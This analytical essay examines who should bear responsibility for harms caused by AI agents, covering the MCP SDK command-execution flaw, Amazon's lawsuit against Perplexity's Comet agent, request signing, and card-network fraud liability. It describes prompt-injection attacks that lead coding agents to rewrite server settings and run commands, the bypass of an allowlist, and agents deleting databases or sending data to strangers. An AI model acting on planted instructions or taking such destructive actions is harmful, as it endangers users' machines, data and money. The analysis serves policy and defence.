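The sharpest argument about MCP's responsibilities concerns servers that run on the user's own machine. The client starts these servers by running a command from its settings. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security reported that the official SDKs will run any command they receive. Anyone who can change the settings can therefore run commands on that machine and read its stored data and passwords.

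OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes several ways to do this. Some AI products let people enter the settings on a web page, in some cases without logging in. In code editors, planted text could lead the agent to change the settings, and in one editor, Windsurf, this needed no action by the user. OX also submitted a malicious test entry to 11 public directories of MCP servers, and nine accepted it. It ran commands on six live platforms and listed ten affected products, three of which had a fix when OX published.

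OX's estimates of total exposure are less convincing. It cites 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The downloads include copies of the libraries in programs that give outsiders no access to their settings. OX also doesn't explain in its announcement how it got from 7,000 servers to 200,000 instances. It sells a product that detects the problem, so it benefits from high estimates. The six platforms and ten products are much better evidence, and they are enough to show that the problem is serious.

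OX had repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the SDKs. According to OX, Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected", and said that the design was a secure default and that developers were responsible for checking what they passed to it. The project's security guidance similarly describes the way clients communicate with local servers as "not inherently vulnerable" and emphasises consent and sandboxes.

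One argument in Anthropic's favour is that the risk resembles that of installing any software package. Anyone who installs a package runs a stranger's code with their own permissions, and few people would call that a flaw in the installer. The command that starts a local server is meant to run a program, and if the server's author is malicious, even careful checks of that command by the SDK won't protect the user. This argument is persuasive for a developer who chooses and installs a server.

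It works less well for the other cases. Somebody who fills in a web form is not installing software on their own computer, and the command runs on someone else's machine. The Windsurf user did not decide to install anything either. The developers of these products made the mistake of passing untrusted text to a function that runs commands. But when this many separate teams make the same mistake, the library's design is partly to blame, much as Railway's token page was.

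*MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed requiring clients with a one-click installation button to display the full command, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for approval. The MCP specification adopted this rule well before OX's report. Delimarsky acknowledged that users may approve a malicious command anyway, and that a skilled attacker can make one look legitimate. Because the rule addresses installation, it also offers little protection when an agent rewrites the settings of an editor that is already running.

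OX suggests two changes to the SDKs. One is "manifest-only execution", which presumably means that an SDK would start only the servers declared in a separate file. The other is an allowlist of permitted commands. Either change would reach every program that updated its SDK. Otherwise, each of the more than 200 open-source projects that OX counts as affected would need its own fix.

OX's own findings show the limits of both allowlists and manifests. Upsonic, one of the ten products in its findings, already had an allowlist, and the researchers got past it by giving unexpected options to a permitted program. An allowlist that permits the usual package installers also permits whatever packages they fetch. A manifest is only as reliable as the process that approves it, and nine of the 11 directories accepted OX's malicious entry.

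A safer default would have helped most with carelessly built applications. If the SDK had refused unfamiliar commands until a developer explicitly permitted them, a team that had unintentionally let strangers choose a command would probably have discovered the mistake in testing. The default could not have protected anyone who chose to install a malicious server, or anyone using a program whose developer had turned off the check to get an unusual server working or had kept an old SDK.

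Even so, Anthropic's answer looks too narrow. Anthropic was right that this part of MCP is meant to run commands, but that doesn't settle how easy it should be to run them by accident. Calabresi would ask who could prevent the accidents most cheaply. For a malicious package, that may be the directory that lists it or the user. For a web form that runs commands on its host, a warning and an extra setting in the official SDKs would have taken far less work than 200 separate repairs. The official changelog for the July revision lists no changes to how clients start local servers.

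### Who governs MCP now

OX directed its demands at Anthropic, which it described as the creator and maintainer of MCP. Anthropic did create MCP, but the protocol now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Changes require a public proposal with a sponsor. Anthropic's staff are still prominent among the people who run the project, but they now share that work with people from other companies, including Nick Cooper of OpenAI, a core maintainer. The group that works on tool labels includes people from Microsoft, AWS and Cloudflare.

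Most of these companies make both hosts and servers. They know the practical problems well, but any strict new rule would create work for their own developers, which may be one reason so much of the specification is advice. Pressure for firmer rules also comes from outside. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises developers on the current version and identifies areas where the protocol itself may need to change.

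The foundation can write a requirement into the specification, but it cannot force servers to comply. The makers of popular hosts have more power to do so. They could refuse to connect to remote servers that handle private data without OAuth, or leave those servers out of their directories, much as browser makers came to put pressure on websites that had neglected optional security. Anthropic's directory brings servers an audience of millions, so a listing requirement there would probably change more servers than another MUST in the specification. It would not affect servers that developers install by hand, and each host maker that imposed such a requirement would risk losing users to a less demanding rival.

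## Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity and the right of services to refuse agents

A service can shut out agents, just as the makers of popular hosts can shut out careless MCP servers. Amazon sought the power to do so in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, could shop on Amazon for its users. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, this was Amazon's first legal action against an AI company over shopping agents. The dispute is about whether an agent that has its user's permission also needs the shop's permission.

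### What Comet did in customers' accounts

Comet runs on the user's computer, like Google Chrome, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. Suppose a user who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to buy a phone charger. Judge Smith (2026) describes what happens next in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the opinion of a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser communicates with Amazon.

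Amazon therefore receives requests from the customer's own computer, already logged in to the customer's password-protected account. Each request from a browser includes a line of text, called a user-agent string, that normally names the browser and can also identify an AI agent. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site. The Assistant did neither. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), sent a few days before the lawsuit, Amazon complained that Comet identified itself as Chrome.

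Amazon wanted the label largely because it would make the Assistant easy to block. Perplexity had good reason to expect a block, since Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that his company's AI products could not use the store. In August 2025 Amazon detected and blocked the Assistant. According to Amazon's complaint, Perplexity got around the block within 24 hours by updating its software. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user-agent string.

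### The hacking claim in two courts

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law that dates from 1984, and under a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information by doing so. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

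On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant while a case continues. She had earlier called the question close. According to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*, she reasoned that a customer's permission does not necessarily amount to permission from Amazon. She relied on a 2016 appeal decision against Power Ventures, a company that had sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent and continued after Facebook told it to stop. She accepted as losses the hours that Amazon's staff had spent building tools to detect and block Comet.

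Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, the judge refused Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond against Perplexity's losses. But the appeals court suspended the injunction before it took effect.

On 4 August the appeals court vacated it. Perplexity had compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number without anyone thinking that Apple has entered Amazon's computers. Amazon replied that Safari does not decide where to click, whereas the Assistant navigates by itself under instructions from Perplexity's servers. Smith agreed with Perplexity that the customer was the one who had accessed Amazon, reasoning that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer,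 which means a person, and the Assistant is a tool. Perplexity had received screenshots and sent back instructions, but on the evidence so far its servers had never entered Amazon's.

The panel's second reason seems stronger. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve real ambiguities in it against liability. If Perplexity had violated it, customers who used Comet might be guilty of helping. The Knight First Amendment Institute had warned in a brief to the court that Amazon's interpretation could also discourage journalists and researchers who study online platforms, often using automated tools with the consent of account holders.

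The argument about access is less satisfying. Perplexity's servers work out the Assistant's steps, so it is odd to say that Perplexity isn't accessing Amazon just because its instructions pass through the customer's computer. Smith acknowledged that no earlier case fitted well, and left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that counts as access. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Ballard Spahr point out in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* that a claim of unlawful access is now harder to sustain when the agent works through the customer's own account and device than when the AI company connects directly. Which of these routes the agent uses has little to do with how safe the customer is.

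MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon asked for a rehearing and that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. The case then returned to Judge Chesney's court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon can prove it, because Smith limited the ruling to the record before the court. For now, Amazon has no injunction against Comet.

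### Whose permission should count

Besides its hacking claim, Amazon makes the broader argument that services should be able to refuse agents. When it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September 2026, its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. According to MLex (2026), Amazon told the appeals court that site owners are "entitled, and best positioned" to guard against agents' rogue actions and unintended consequences.

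In the second half of that phrase, Amazon claims to be what Calabresi would call the least-cost avoider, and it is partly right. Amazon knows the account's past orders, its saved addresses and what the agent is trying to buy, and it can refuse an order no matter which model proposed it. But like the email service in the calendar example, it doesn't receive the user's instruction or the text the agent has read elsewhere, so it can't tell whether an order for six chargers is a mistake.

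Perplexity argues that customers have a "right to choose their own AI", in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). The customer is entitled to open the account, read the order history and buy things, and has asked a program to help. Websites do not generally choose which browser their visitors use, or whether a blind visitor may use software to read the page aloud. If a shop could forbid any program it disliked, it could also forbid one that compares its prices with a rival's.

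Neither analogy quite fits. A delivery app advertises a restaurant's food to the public and takes orders in its own name, while Comet acts inside the customer's existing account. Unlike a screen reader, Comet makes purchases and sends pictures of private account pages to Perplexity. The customer may not have understood that Perplexity would receive those pictures, and Perplexity is poorly placed to judge whether the customer did.

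The August ruling did not settle who is right about this. Smith wrote in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users. Amazon can also keep trying to block agents by technical means. But the terms are awkward for a shop to enforce. According to the popup that Muse's users saw, an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". The people in breach are therefore Amazon's own customers, and closing their accounts would cost it sales.

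### How an agent can sign its requests

A user-agent string is weak evidence of identity because any program can send any string, so a criminal's script could send one that names Comet. A working group called Web Bot Auth is developing a stronger method at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The method uses a private digital key to create signatures and a matching public key that anyone can use to check them but not to create new ones.

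1. The agent's operator, such as OpenAI, creates the two keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, the operator's software uses the private key to sign selected parts of the request, including the name of the site it is visiting. It also signs the time and an expiry time.
3. The software attaches the signature to the request in extra headers, along with a pointer to the operator's website.
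4. The shop, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks that it matches the signature. It also checks that the signature is meant for this site and has not expired.
5. The shop then applies its own policy. It might let the agent look at products but not open accounts, or limit how many pages the agent can load in a minute.

If the check succeeds, the shop knows that someone with the operator's private key recently signed the request for this site. An eavesdropper who copied the signature could reuse it only on the same site and only until it expired, and the shop can prevent this by rejecting any signature it has already received.

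The signature does not show that the operator is honest, since anybody can register a website and publish a key. It does not show that the user consented either, because a hijacked agent that orders gift cards for a stranger still signs its requests validly. The signature also does not have to cover the contents of the order. Payment companies are working on separate ways to tie an agent's purchase to its user's approval.

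A missing signature does little to reveal an agent, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. If Amazon accepted only signed agents, an agent could leave out the signature and pass as a person, as Amazon says Comet did. Amazon would still need to detect agents from their behaviour. Signing therefore helps agents that services would accept much more than it hinders agents they would refuse.

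Signing is also easiest for agents that run on their operator's computers, where the private key can stay secret. If Perplexity put its key inside every copy of Comet, somebody would soon extract it. Perplexity's servers could sign instead, since the Assistant consults them anyway, but Perplexity would have to keep the customer's own clicks separate from the agent's. The August ruling gives the most protection to agents that work from the customer's device, so current law slightly favours the design that is harder to identify.

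Several large companies have adopted the method. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025, and Google has been testing signatures with one of its own agents. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites, checks signatures for its customers. Amazon's AWS lets customers' agents sign requests and offers a firewall that can verify signatures. It is unclear from these announcements how much agent traffic is signed. The disputes of 2026 suggest that identification is far from universal, since Amazon complained in September that Muse did not identify itself while browsing.

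### Security reasons and commercial ones

Amazon's security concerns have some basis, since planted instructions have often worked on browser agents in tests. But Amazon produced surprisingly little evidence of danger on its own site. Smith noted that only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that the website wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity said that the expert had been unable to reproduce the risks fully and that Perplexity had since dealt with them. Amazon submitted this evidence to seek a preliminary order, so it may have more to present at trial.

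Amazon's most serious allegation about Muse was that the agent appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said in its launch announcement that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, and that it can use details in secure storage without seeing them. Outsiders can't easily tell which description is accurate. Meta could invite an independent security firm to examine the storage, which would help customers more than another statement from either company.

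Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. It argued in court that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method. Some customers would be worse off, but Smith thought this harm rather abstract because they can stop using the agent if they dislike its choices. The objections also reflect Amazon's commercial interest, since it earns money when people look at its pages and an agent that goes straight to the charger skips the advertisements.

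In its appeal, Perplexity accused Amazon of protecting its own AI tools and wanting to "bombard" users with ads, according to Atkins (2026) in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. Amazon's tools include Rufus, a shopping assistant, and Buy For Me, which buys from other brands' sites for people using Amazon's app (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes Amazon's block on Meta's Muse assistant as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Perplexity wants that relationship too. A company whose agent chooses where millions of people shop could one day charge the shops for its recommendations.

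A security measure can be useful even if it has a commercial motive. Railway's delay on deletions protects its reputation as well as its customers' data. But when a service competes with the agents it checks, outsiders can't easily tell whether a rule is a precaution or a way to shut out competitors. Two signs are whether the service applies the same rules to its own agent and whether it refuses only dangerous actions or refuses the agent altogether. If Amazon were worried mainly about mistaken purchases, it could let identified agents fill a basket and ask the customer to confirm the order on a phone. Customers could then still choose their agent, but this wouldn't stop Perplexity from receiving screenshots.

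Business software has the same conflict. In May 2025 Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack, changed Slack's terms to ban outside programs from exporting messages in bulk or using the data to train language models. Slack also limited many new commercial apps outside its marketplace to one request a minute for message history, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, an app would need about 15 months to read ten million messages. The changes hurt companies such as Glean, whose AI search tool indexes a customer's documents and messages. Glean told its customers that the changes would hamper their use of their own data.

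Salesforce presented the change as a way to protect customers' data, and the concern was reasonable because every outside index is another copy that someone could steal. A few months later, thieves used access tokens taken from Drift, a third-party chat tool, to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. But Salesforce also sells AI agents that use Slack data, and it replaced bulk access with a search interface that it controls. An employer that had weighed the risk and still preferred Glean's index could no longer choose it. Employers can usually judge that risk better than consumers can, so the blanket ban is harder to defend than a default that large customers could change.

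### What a small service can check

Amazon had staff to write detection tools and lawyers to pursue Perplexity through two courts, but by its own account, a software update defeated its block within a day. A shop with three employees would probably never have noticed the Assistant, because its order system would have recorded the order as a customer's purchase.

Sheridan and colleagues advise retailers to respond to the ruling with clearer terms of use, bot detection, stronger authentication, limits on transaction speed, and records of every attempt to evade a block. This is good advice for a company with a security team. A small shop can copy the terms of use cheaply, but terms do little by themselves against an agent that doesn't identify itself, and the shop is unlikely to sue.

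The shop can more realistically pay a company like Cloudflare to do the checks. Cloudflare can verify signatures for a million sites at little extra cost for each, so the shop only has to choose a policy. But this arrangement gives a few intermediaries much of the power that Amazon claims for itself. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising the programs it uses to read websites and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused ordinary crawling with requests made for users. Whoever was right, one company's decision affected how Perplexity's software fared on a large part of the web. A new agent developer without Perplexity's money would find such a decision much harder to survive.

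The shop may also have little wish to refuse agents. It has no advertising business to protect and no assistant of its own, and an agent that finds its phone charger brings in a sale it might otherwise have lost to Amazon. It wants to avoid fraudulent orders and costly returns, and it doesn't always need to know whether the buyer is an agent to do that. It can hold an unusually large order for a day, or email the account holder when the delivery address changes. These checks catch some thieves and some confused agents, and the shop's software supplier can build them once for all its customers. They are less useful when the harm is immediate, as when a clinic's website shows a patient's records to whoever has logged in.

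## How card networks moved fraud losses to drive security

Few small shops buy security equipment unprompted. Most American shops now have chip-reading card terminals largely because card networks such as Visa and Mastercard changed who paid for fraud. In an older dispute about cash machines, banks had already shown how much liability for fraud can affect security.

### The burden of proof at cash machines

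In the 1980s and early 1990s, bank customers in Britain and the United States complained of "phantom withdrawals", cash machine withdrawals made without their knowledge. Neither the bank nor the customer could easily prove what had happened, so the outcome depended on who had the burden of proof. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) compared the two countries.

In 1980 a customer told a New York court that she had not made a withdrawal from her account. The bank's expert said she must have made it, but the court believed her. The Federal Reserve then required American banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove fraud by the customer. Many banks installed cameras in their cash machines. Some customers lied to get refunds, but by one estimate this cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year.

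When customers disputed cash machine withdrawals, British banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. The banks argued that a computer fault would produce false withdrawals all over the country, so withdrawals near a customer's home had to be the customer's fault. But bank staff who stole cards and PINs also tended to use machines near the victim's home. Branches turned complaints away, so the banks had no central records that could have corrected the mistake. In June 1992 a minister said that errors affected at most two withdrawals in three million. During a lawsuit by customers, that estimate rose in stages to one in 34,000.

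According to Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard*, American banks spent less on security than European ones and suffered much less fraud. In *Security Economics*, Anderson recalls that the economist Hal Varian attributed this to moral hazard: British banks did not bear the losses from their carelessness, so they became careless. The size of the difference is uncertain because the British figures were poor and Anderson advised the customers who sued. But banks also became careless in Norway and the Netherlands, where, as in Britain, the customer had to prove the bank wrong.

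### Who pays for a $500 counterfeit purchase

A card payment usually involves five parties. The cardholder pays a merchant with a card from an issuing bank, or issuer. The merchant's bank collects the money. A network such as Visa connects the two banks and sets rules that bind them by contract, and the merchant's bank binds the merchant in turn.

The magnetic stripe on a card gives every terminal the same data, so a thief who copies the stripe can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each transaction, which makes copied data nearly useless. But this works only if the issuer supplies a chip card and the merchant installs a terminal that reads it. Until October 2015, American issuers generally bore the losses from fraud in shops, so a chip terminal that cost a merchant around $1,000 would mostly have reduced the issuer's losses.

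In many other countries, governments had pushed the change to chip cards. In the United States, the card networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that they would shift some fraud losses on 1 October 2015. If a thief copies a customer's card and uses the duplicate to buy a $500 television, Visa's *EMV Liability Shift* sets out who bears the loss for each combination of card and terminal. EMV is the chip standard, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa.

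| Card the bank had issued | Merchant's terminal | Who lost the $500 before October 2015 | Who loses it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Issuer | Issuer |
| Stripe only | Chip | Issuer | Issuer |
| Chip | Stripe only | Issuer | Merchant |
| Chip | Chip | Issuer | Issuer |

The shift changed who pays only when the bank has invested in chips and the merchant has not. The merchant is then liable, and can avoid this liability by upgrading. Nobody has to investigate which side was careless, because the banks' records show what kind of card and terminal were involved. The networks gave fuel pumps a later deadline and postponed it twice, the second time to April 2021. The shift does not apply to online purchases. Visa also excluded lost and stolen cards, while Mastercard, American Express and Discover included them.

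The networks move the money through a process called a chargeback. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) describes the steps, which for the television would go roughly as follows.

1. The cardholder finds the purchase on a statement and reports it to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks whether the network's rules make the merchant liable. If they don't, the issuer absorbs the loss. If they do, it starts a chargeback.
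3. The network screens the claim and forwards it to the merchant's side, where the company that processes the merchant's payments returns the $500 from the merchant's account.
4. The merchant accepts the loss or disputes it with evidence.
5. If the two sides still disagree, the case can go to arbitration, and the network decides who pays.

Some chargeback disputes take more than a year. The thief usually still has the goods at the end, so the chargeback only determines which business pays for the fraud.

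### What changed after October 2015

Merchants installed the terminals. Visa (2019) counted 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million, about 80% of storefronts, in June 2019. Fumiko Hayashi reports in a 2025 briefing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City that chip cards read by chip terminals accounted for less than 5% of in-person card transactions in 2015 and nearly 90% in 2022, excluding prepaid cards.

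Fuel stations are the best evidence that the liability rule caused much of the growth in chip payments. In the data Hayashi and colleagues collected, chip transactions made up 26% of the value of in-person payments in the year after the shift, but only 1% at fuel stations, which did not yet face the new liability. Pumps are also awkward to replace, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

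Merchants with more to lose also upgraded faster. On stripe payments, department stores lost about $25 to fraud per $10,000 of sales, and restaurants lost about $3. At those rates, a department store would recover the cost of a $1,000 terminal after about $390,000 of stripe sales, and a restaurant after about $3.3 million. Chip transactions had reached 32% of in-person sales at the department stores and 13% at the restaurants. The liability shift let a restaurant wait if it judged the risk to be small, whereas a government mandate would have made both buy terminals by the same date.

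The fall in counterfeit fraud is harder to measure. Visa reports that in early 2019 the dollar value of counterfeit fraud was 87% lower than in 2015 at merchants that had upgraded. That figure overstates the policy's effect, since thieves could take their fake cards to shops that hadn't upgraded. Fraud losses at fuel stations, for instance, roughly quadrupled in the year after the shift. Across all American merchants, Visa reports a 62% fall, which is still large.

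Hayashi's figures for debit cards are less encouraging. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud cost $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person spending in 2015, $6.60 in 2017 and $9.10 in 2021. On the smaller debit networks, which traditionally require a PIN, it fell from $3.20 in 2015 to $1.70 in 2021. These results don't contradict Visa's, which include credit cards and stop in 2019, but they suggest that some of the gains on debit cards did not last. Hayashi partly attributes this to skimming, in which criminals attach devices to pumps and cash machines to copy cards' magnetic stripes. They then make a card with a deliberately damaged chip, so the terminal falls back to reading the stripe and bypasses the chip's protection.

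Thieves could also buy online, where chips don't prevent fraud. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018) found in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, most of it online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud therefore rose. In Britain, which had introduced chips a decade earlier, fraud by internet, phone and post rose 118% between 2003 and 2008.

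People were also shopping more online, so displacement explains only part of that increase. In a second briefing for the Kansas City Fed, Hayashi finds that the American rate of remote fraud on debit cards rose no faster just after the shift than just before it. One likely reason is that fraud in shops was still fairly easy, so thieves had less need to switch to remote fraud.

The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* has the newest American figures, which cover debit cards from large banks. In 2023, remote purchases accounted for 54.3% of fraud losses and counterfeit cards for 17.5%. Total losses rose from 7.8 cents per $100 of spending in 2011 to 17.6 cents in 2023. The liability shift got terminals installed, but it did not make debit cards safer overall.

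### The complaint of small merchants

The change was expensive for merchants who were slow to upgrade. Hayashi and colleagues found that merchants' losses from in-person fraud rose from about $1.00 to $6.90 per $10,000 of sales. Most of the increase was losses shifted from banks, since the rate of fraud on magnetic-stripe payments did not rise.

Some merchants had to pay for fraud that their new terminals could have stopped, because they were still waiting for the certification needed to process chip payments. Most of those waiting were small and mid-sized merchants, possibly because payment processors served large chains first. Visa responded by temporarily limiting merchants' liability. From July 2016, issuers could not charge back counterfeit purchases under $25, and from October they had to absorb the losses on an account after its first ten fraudulent transactions.

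By September 2016, a year after the deadline, only 36% of storefronts accepted chip cards. Visa (2016) pointed out that more than three-quarters of the locations accepting them were small and medium-sized businesses. But most shops are small, so this is little evidence of how they fared compared with large chains.

*Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants*, from the lobby group Merchants Payments Coalition, makes the broader complaint that merchants already pay towards expected fraud through card fees and then pay again through chargebacks. Merchants' share of debit fraud losses rose from 38.3% in 2011 to 49.9% in 2023, while the banks' share fell from 59.8% to 28.3%. The Federal Reserve attributes much of the merchants' increase to the growth of online shopping, where merchants have long borne most of the losses, so the chip rule is only partly to blame. The complaint about fees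 is stronger, because a merchant who takes over a bank's risk might reasonably expect a discount.

Cardholders' share of the losses grew even more, from under 2% to 21.8%. Hayashi found no change in consumer protection rules up to 2021 that would explain the rise. Banks may have become stricter about refunds, or customers slower to report fraud. Either way, a rule that divides losses between two businesses may still leave customers bearing some of them.

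### A security standard enforced by audit

A liability shift at the till does little to stop shops from storing card numbers carelessly. If thieves copy one shop's records and use the numbers at a hundred others, the losses fall on those other shops and on the cardholders' banks, which may never learn where the numbers leaked.

The networks deal with this problem through the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), introduced in 2004. It lists precautions for companies that handle card data, such as encrypting card numbers and limiting which employees can see them. The networks require merchants' banks to enforce the standard, and the banks write it into their contracts with merchants. The largest merchants undergo a formal assessment every year, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire. A merchant that doesn't comply can face penalties or, in the worst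 case, lose the ability to take cards.

PCI DSS can influence a careless shop even when nobody can trace the harm back to that shop. But an assessment describes a company at one moment, and the company may prepare more for passing it than for preventing theft. Heartland Payment Systems, a large American payment processor, had passed an assessment the year before it disclosed an enormous theft of card data in January 2009. A questionnaire that a shopkeeper fills in alone is an even weaker check. The chip rule is less exposed to this problem because a merchant with a stripe-only terminal loses money when the fraud happens, even if it has passed an assessment.

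### Protection from losses for online shops

For online purchases, merchants generally paid for fraud, but the issuer was better placed to stop it because it knew the cardholder's habits and could contact the cardholder directly. This was the reverse of the mismatch in shops. 3-D Secure, which Visa branded as Verified by Visa and Mastercard as SecureCode, gave the issuer a role in checking the purchase. In the first version, the shop's checkout page displayed a window in which the issuer asked for a password. If the issuer accepted the password and the purchase was still fraudulent, the issuer bore the loss instead of the merchant.

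In *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode* (2010), Murdoch and Anderson judged the technology dreadful. The window that asked for a buyer's password had no address bar, so buyers could not tell whether it came from their bank or a thief. When one of them first encountered the system, he phoned his bank, which told him that the genuine site was a fraud. Many banks let buyers choose their password during a purchase after giving little more than a date of birth.

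Verified by Visa, Visa's version of 3-D Secure, had 250 million users, while better-designed login systems had failed to spread. Murdoch and Anderson argue that the rival systems failed because they came without any agreement about liability, whereas 3-D Secure saved merchants money. Banks could then pass the risk on to customers, as the Royal Bank of Scotland did with terms that made them "financially responsible for all uses" of its version. Shifting liability encourages people to adopt whatever measure protects them from losses, so a badly chosen measure can spread as quickly as a good one.

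Merchants also had to consider the sales they might lose. The design consultancy cxpartners watched hundreds of people shop online and says in *Verified by Visa and Mastercard SecureCode are broken and need to be fixed* that its clients completed fewer sales because of the password step. It gives no rate, but even a small effect would have mattered. Remote fraud on debit cards cost American merchants at most about $15 per $10,000 of sales between 2011 and 2019. A shop that keeps a fifth of each sale as profit loses $20 per $10,000 if just 1% of its buyers give up, so it would be better off paying for the fraud. According to PYMNTS's *3D Secure 2.0’s Six Pillars*, only 18% of American transactions used the first version of 3D Secure.

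With the second version, buyers have to answer fewer questions. The merchant sends the issuer details of the purchase, and the issuer compares them with the cardholder's history and can approve the purchase without interrupting the buyer. EMVCo, the company through which the networks manage the standard, calls this a "frictionless flow". If the purchase looks risky, the issuer can still ask for verification, such as a one-time code or a fingerprint. FF News reports that the new version also works inside phone apps.

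EMVCo (2022) lists protection from liability among the benefits of 3-D Secure for merchants, so the bank that decides whether to question the buyer generally pays if it decides wrongly. This is a much better arrangement than the permission prompts in most agent applications, where the developer chooses how often to ask and the user bears the consequences. It also reduces approval fatigue, since most buyers never see a question. Even so, Hayashi (2025) wrote that American merchants had adopted 3-D Secure less widely than those in Australia, Britain and the European Union.

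### What agents would need

To the extent that the card measures worked, they did so because the networks could bind every member by contract, measure losses in dollars and take money back through chargebacks. Hardly any of this is possible when an agent deletes data or sends a message.

No organisation has a card network's power over the companies involved in AI agents. When PocketOS lost its database, no common rules bound Anthropic, Cursor and Railway. The foundation that runs MCP can't fine anyone who ignores its specification. If the makers of popular agent applications set security conditions for their directories, that would be closer to PCI DSS than to a liability shift.

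Losses caused by agents would be difficult to price. A fraudulent $500 purchase costs somebody about $500, but it is much less clear what PocketOS lost when its data disappeared for two days, or what it costs a company when an agent emails its salary data to a stranger. A contract could fix a sum per incident, which would be crude but might still change behaviour. No single company receives a report each time an agent deletes the wrong thing, so there is no equivalent of the card networks' fraud statistics, and without them nobody can tell whether a new rule has worked.

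Reversal can mean undoing an action or compensating the person it harmed, and almost no system exists for compensating people harmed by agents. Railway can now restore a disk for up to 48 hours after it is deleted, but that doesn't compensate a customer for a lost weekend of business, and there is no standard process for claiming that money from Railway, Cursor or anyone else. A chargeback returns the cardholder's money even if the merchant never recovers the stolen television. Compensation would likewise be possible in principle for an email that nobody can retrieve, but it would require an intermediary that holds the parties' money and has the authority to move it. A cloud marketplace that collects customers' payments for agent tools could perhaps play this role.

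Even then, the intermediary would need a simple test of who was at fault. The chip rule decides this by the equipment each side had installed. A similar rule for cloud hosts might make the host pay if it deletes a disk immediately, and the customer pay if the host offered a recovery period and the customer let it lapse. That would have put the PocketOS loss on Railway, the likely least-cost avoider. Fault is harder to assign for a misdirected email, because the dispute is about whether sending it was part of the user's task. Gerdes and colleagues exclude from their fraud figures both accidental payments caused by computer glitches and payments that a deceived account holder authorised, and many agent errors resemble one or the other. Purchases by agents are the easiest case, since they can use the card networks' existing contracts and chargebacks.

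A liability shift for agents would also affect small operators, as the card shift affected small merchants. Many MCP servers are the work of one or two people who charge nothing for them. A shop that upgraded late could at least cover the cost from its sales, but a volunteer facing a claim for somebody's lost database would probably take the server down. Exempting volunteers would keep those servers available but leave some of the least carefully maintained tools outside the rule.

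## Payment protocols for purchases made by agents

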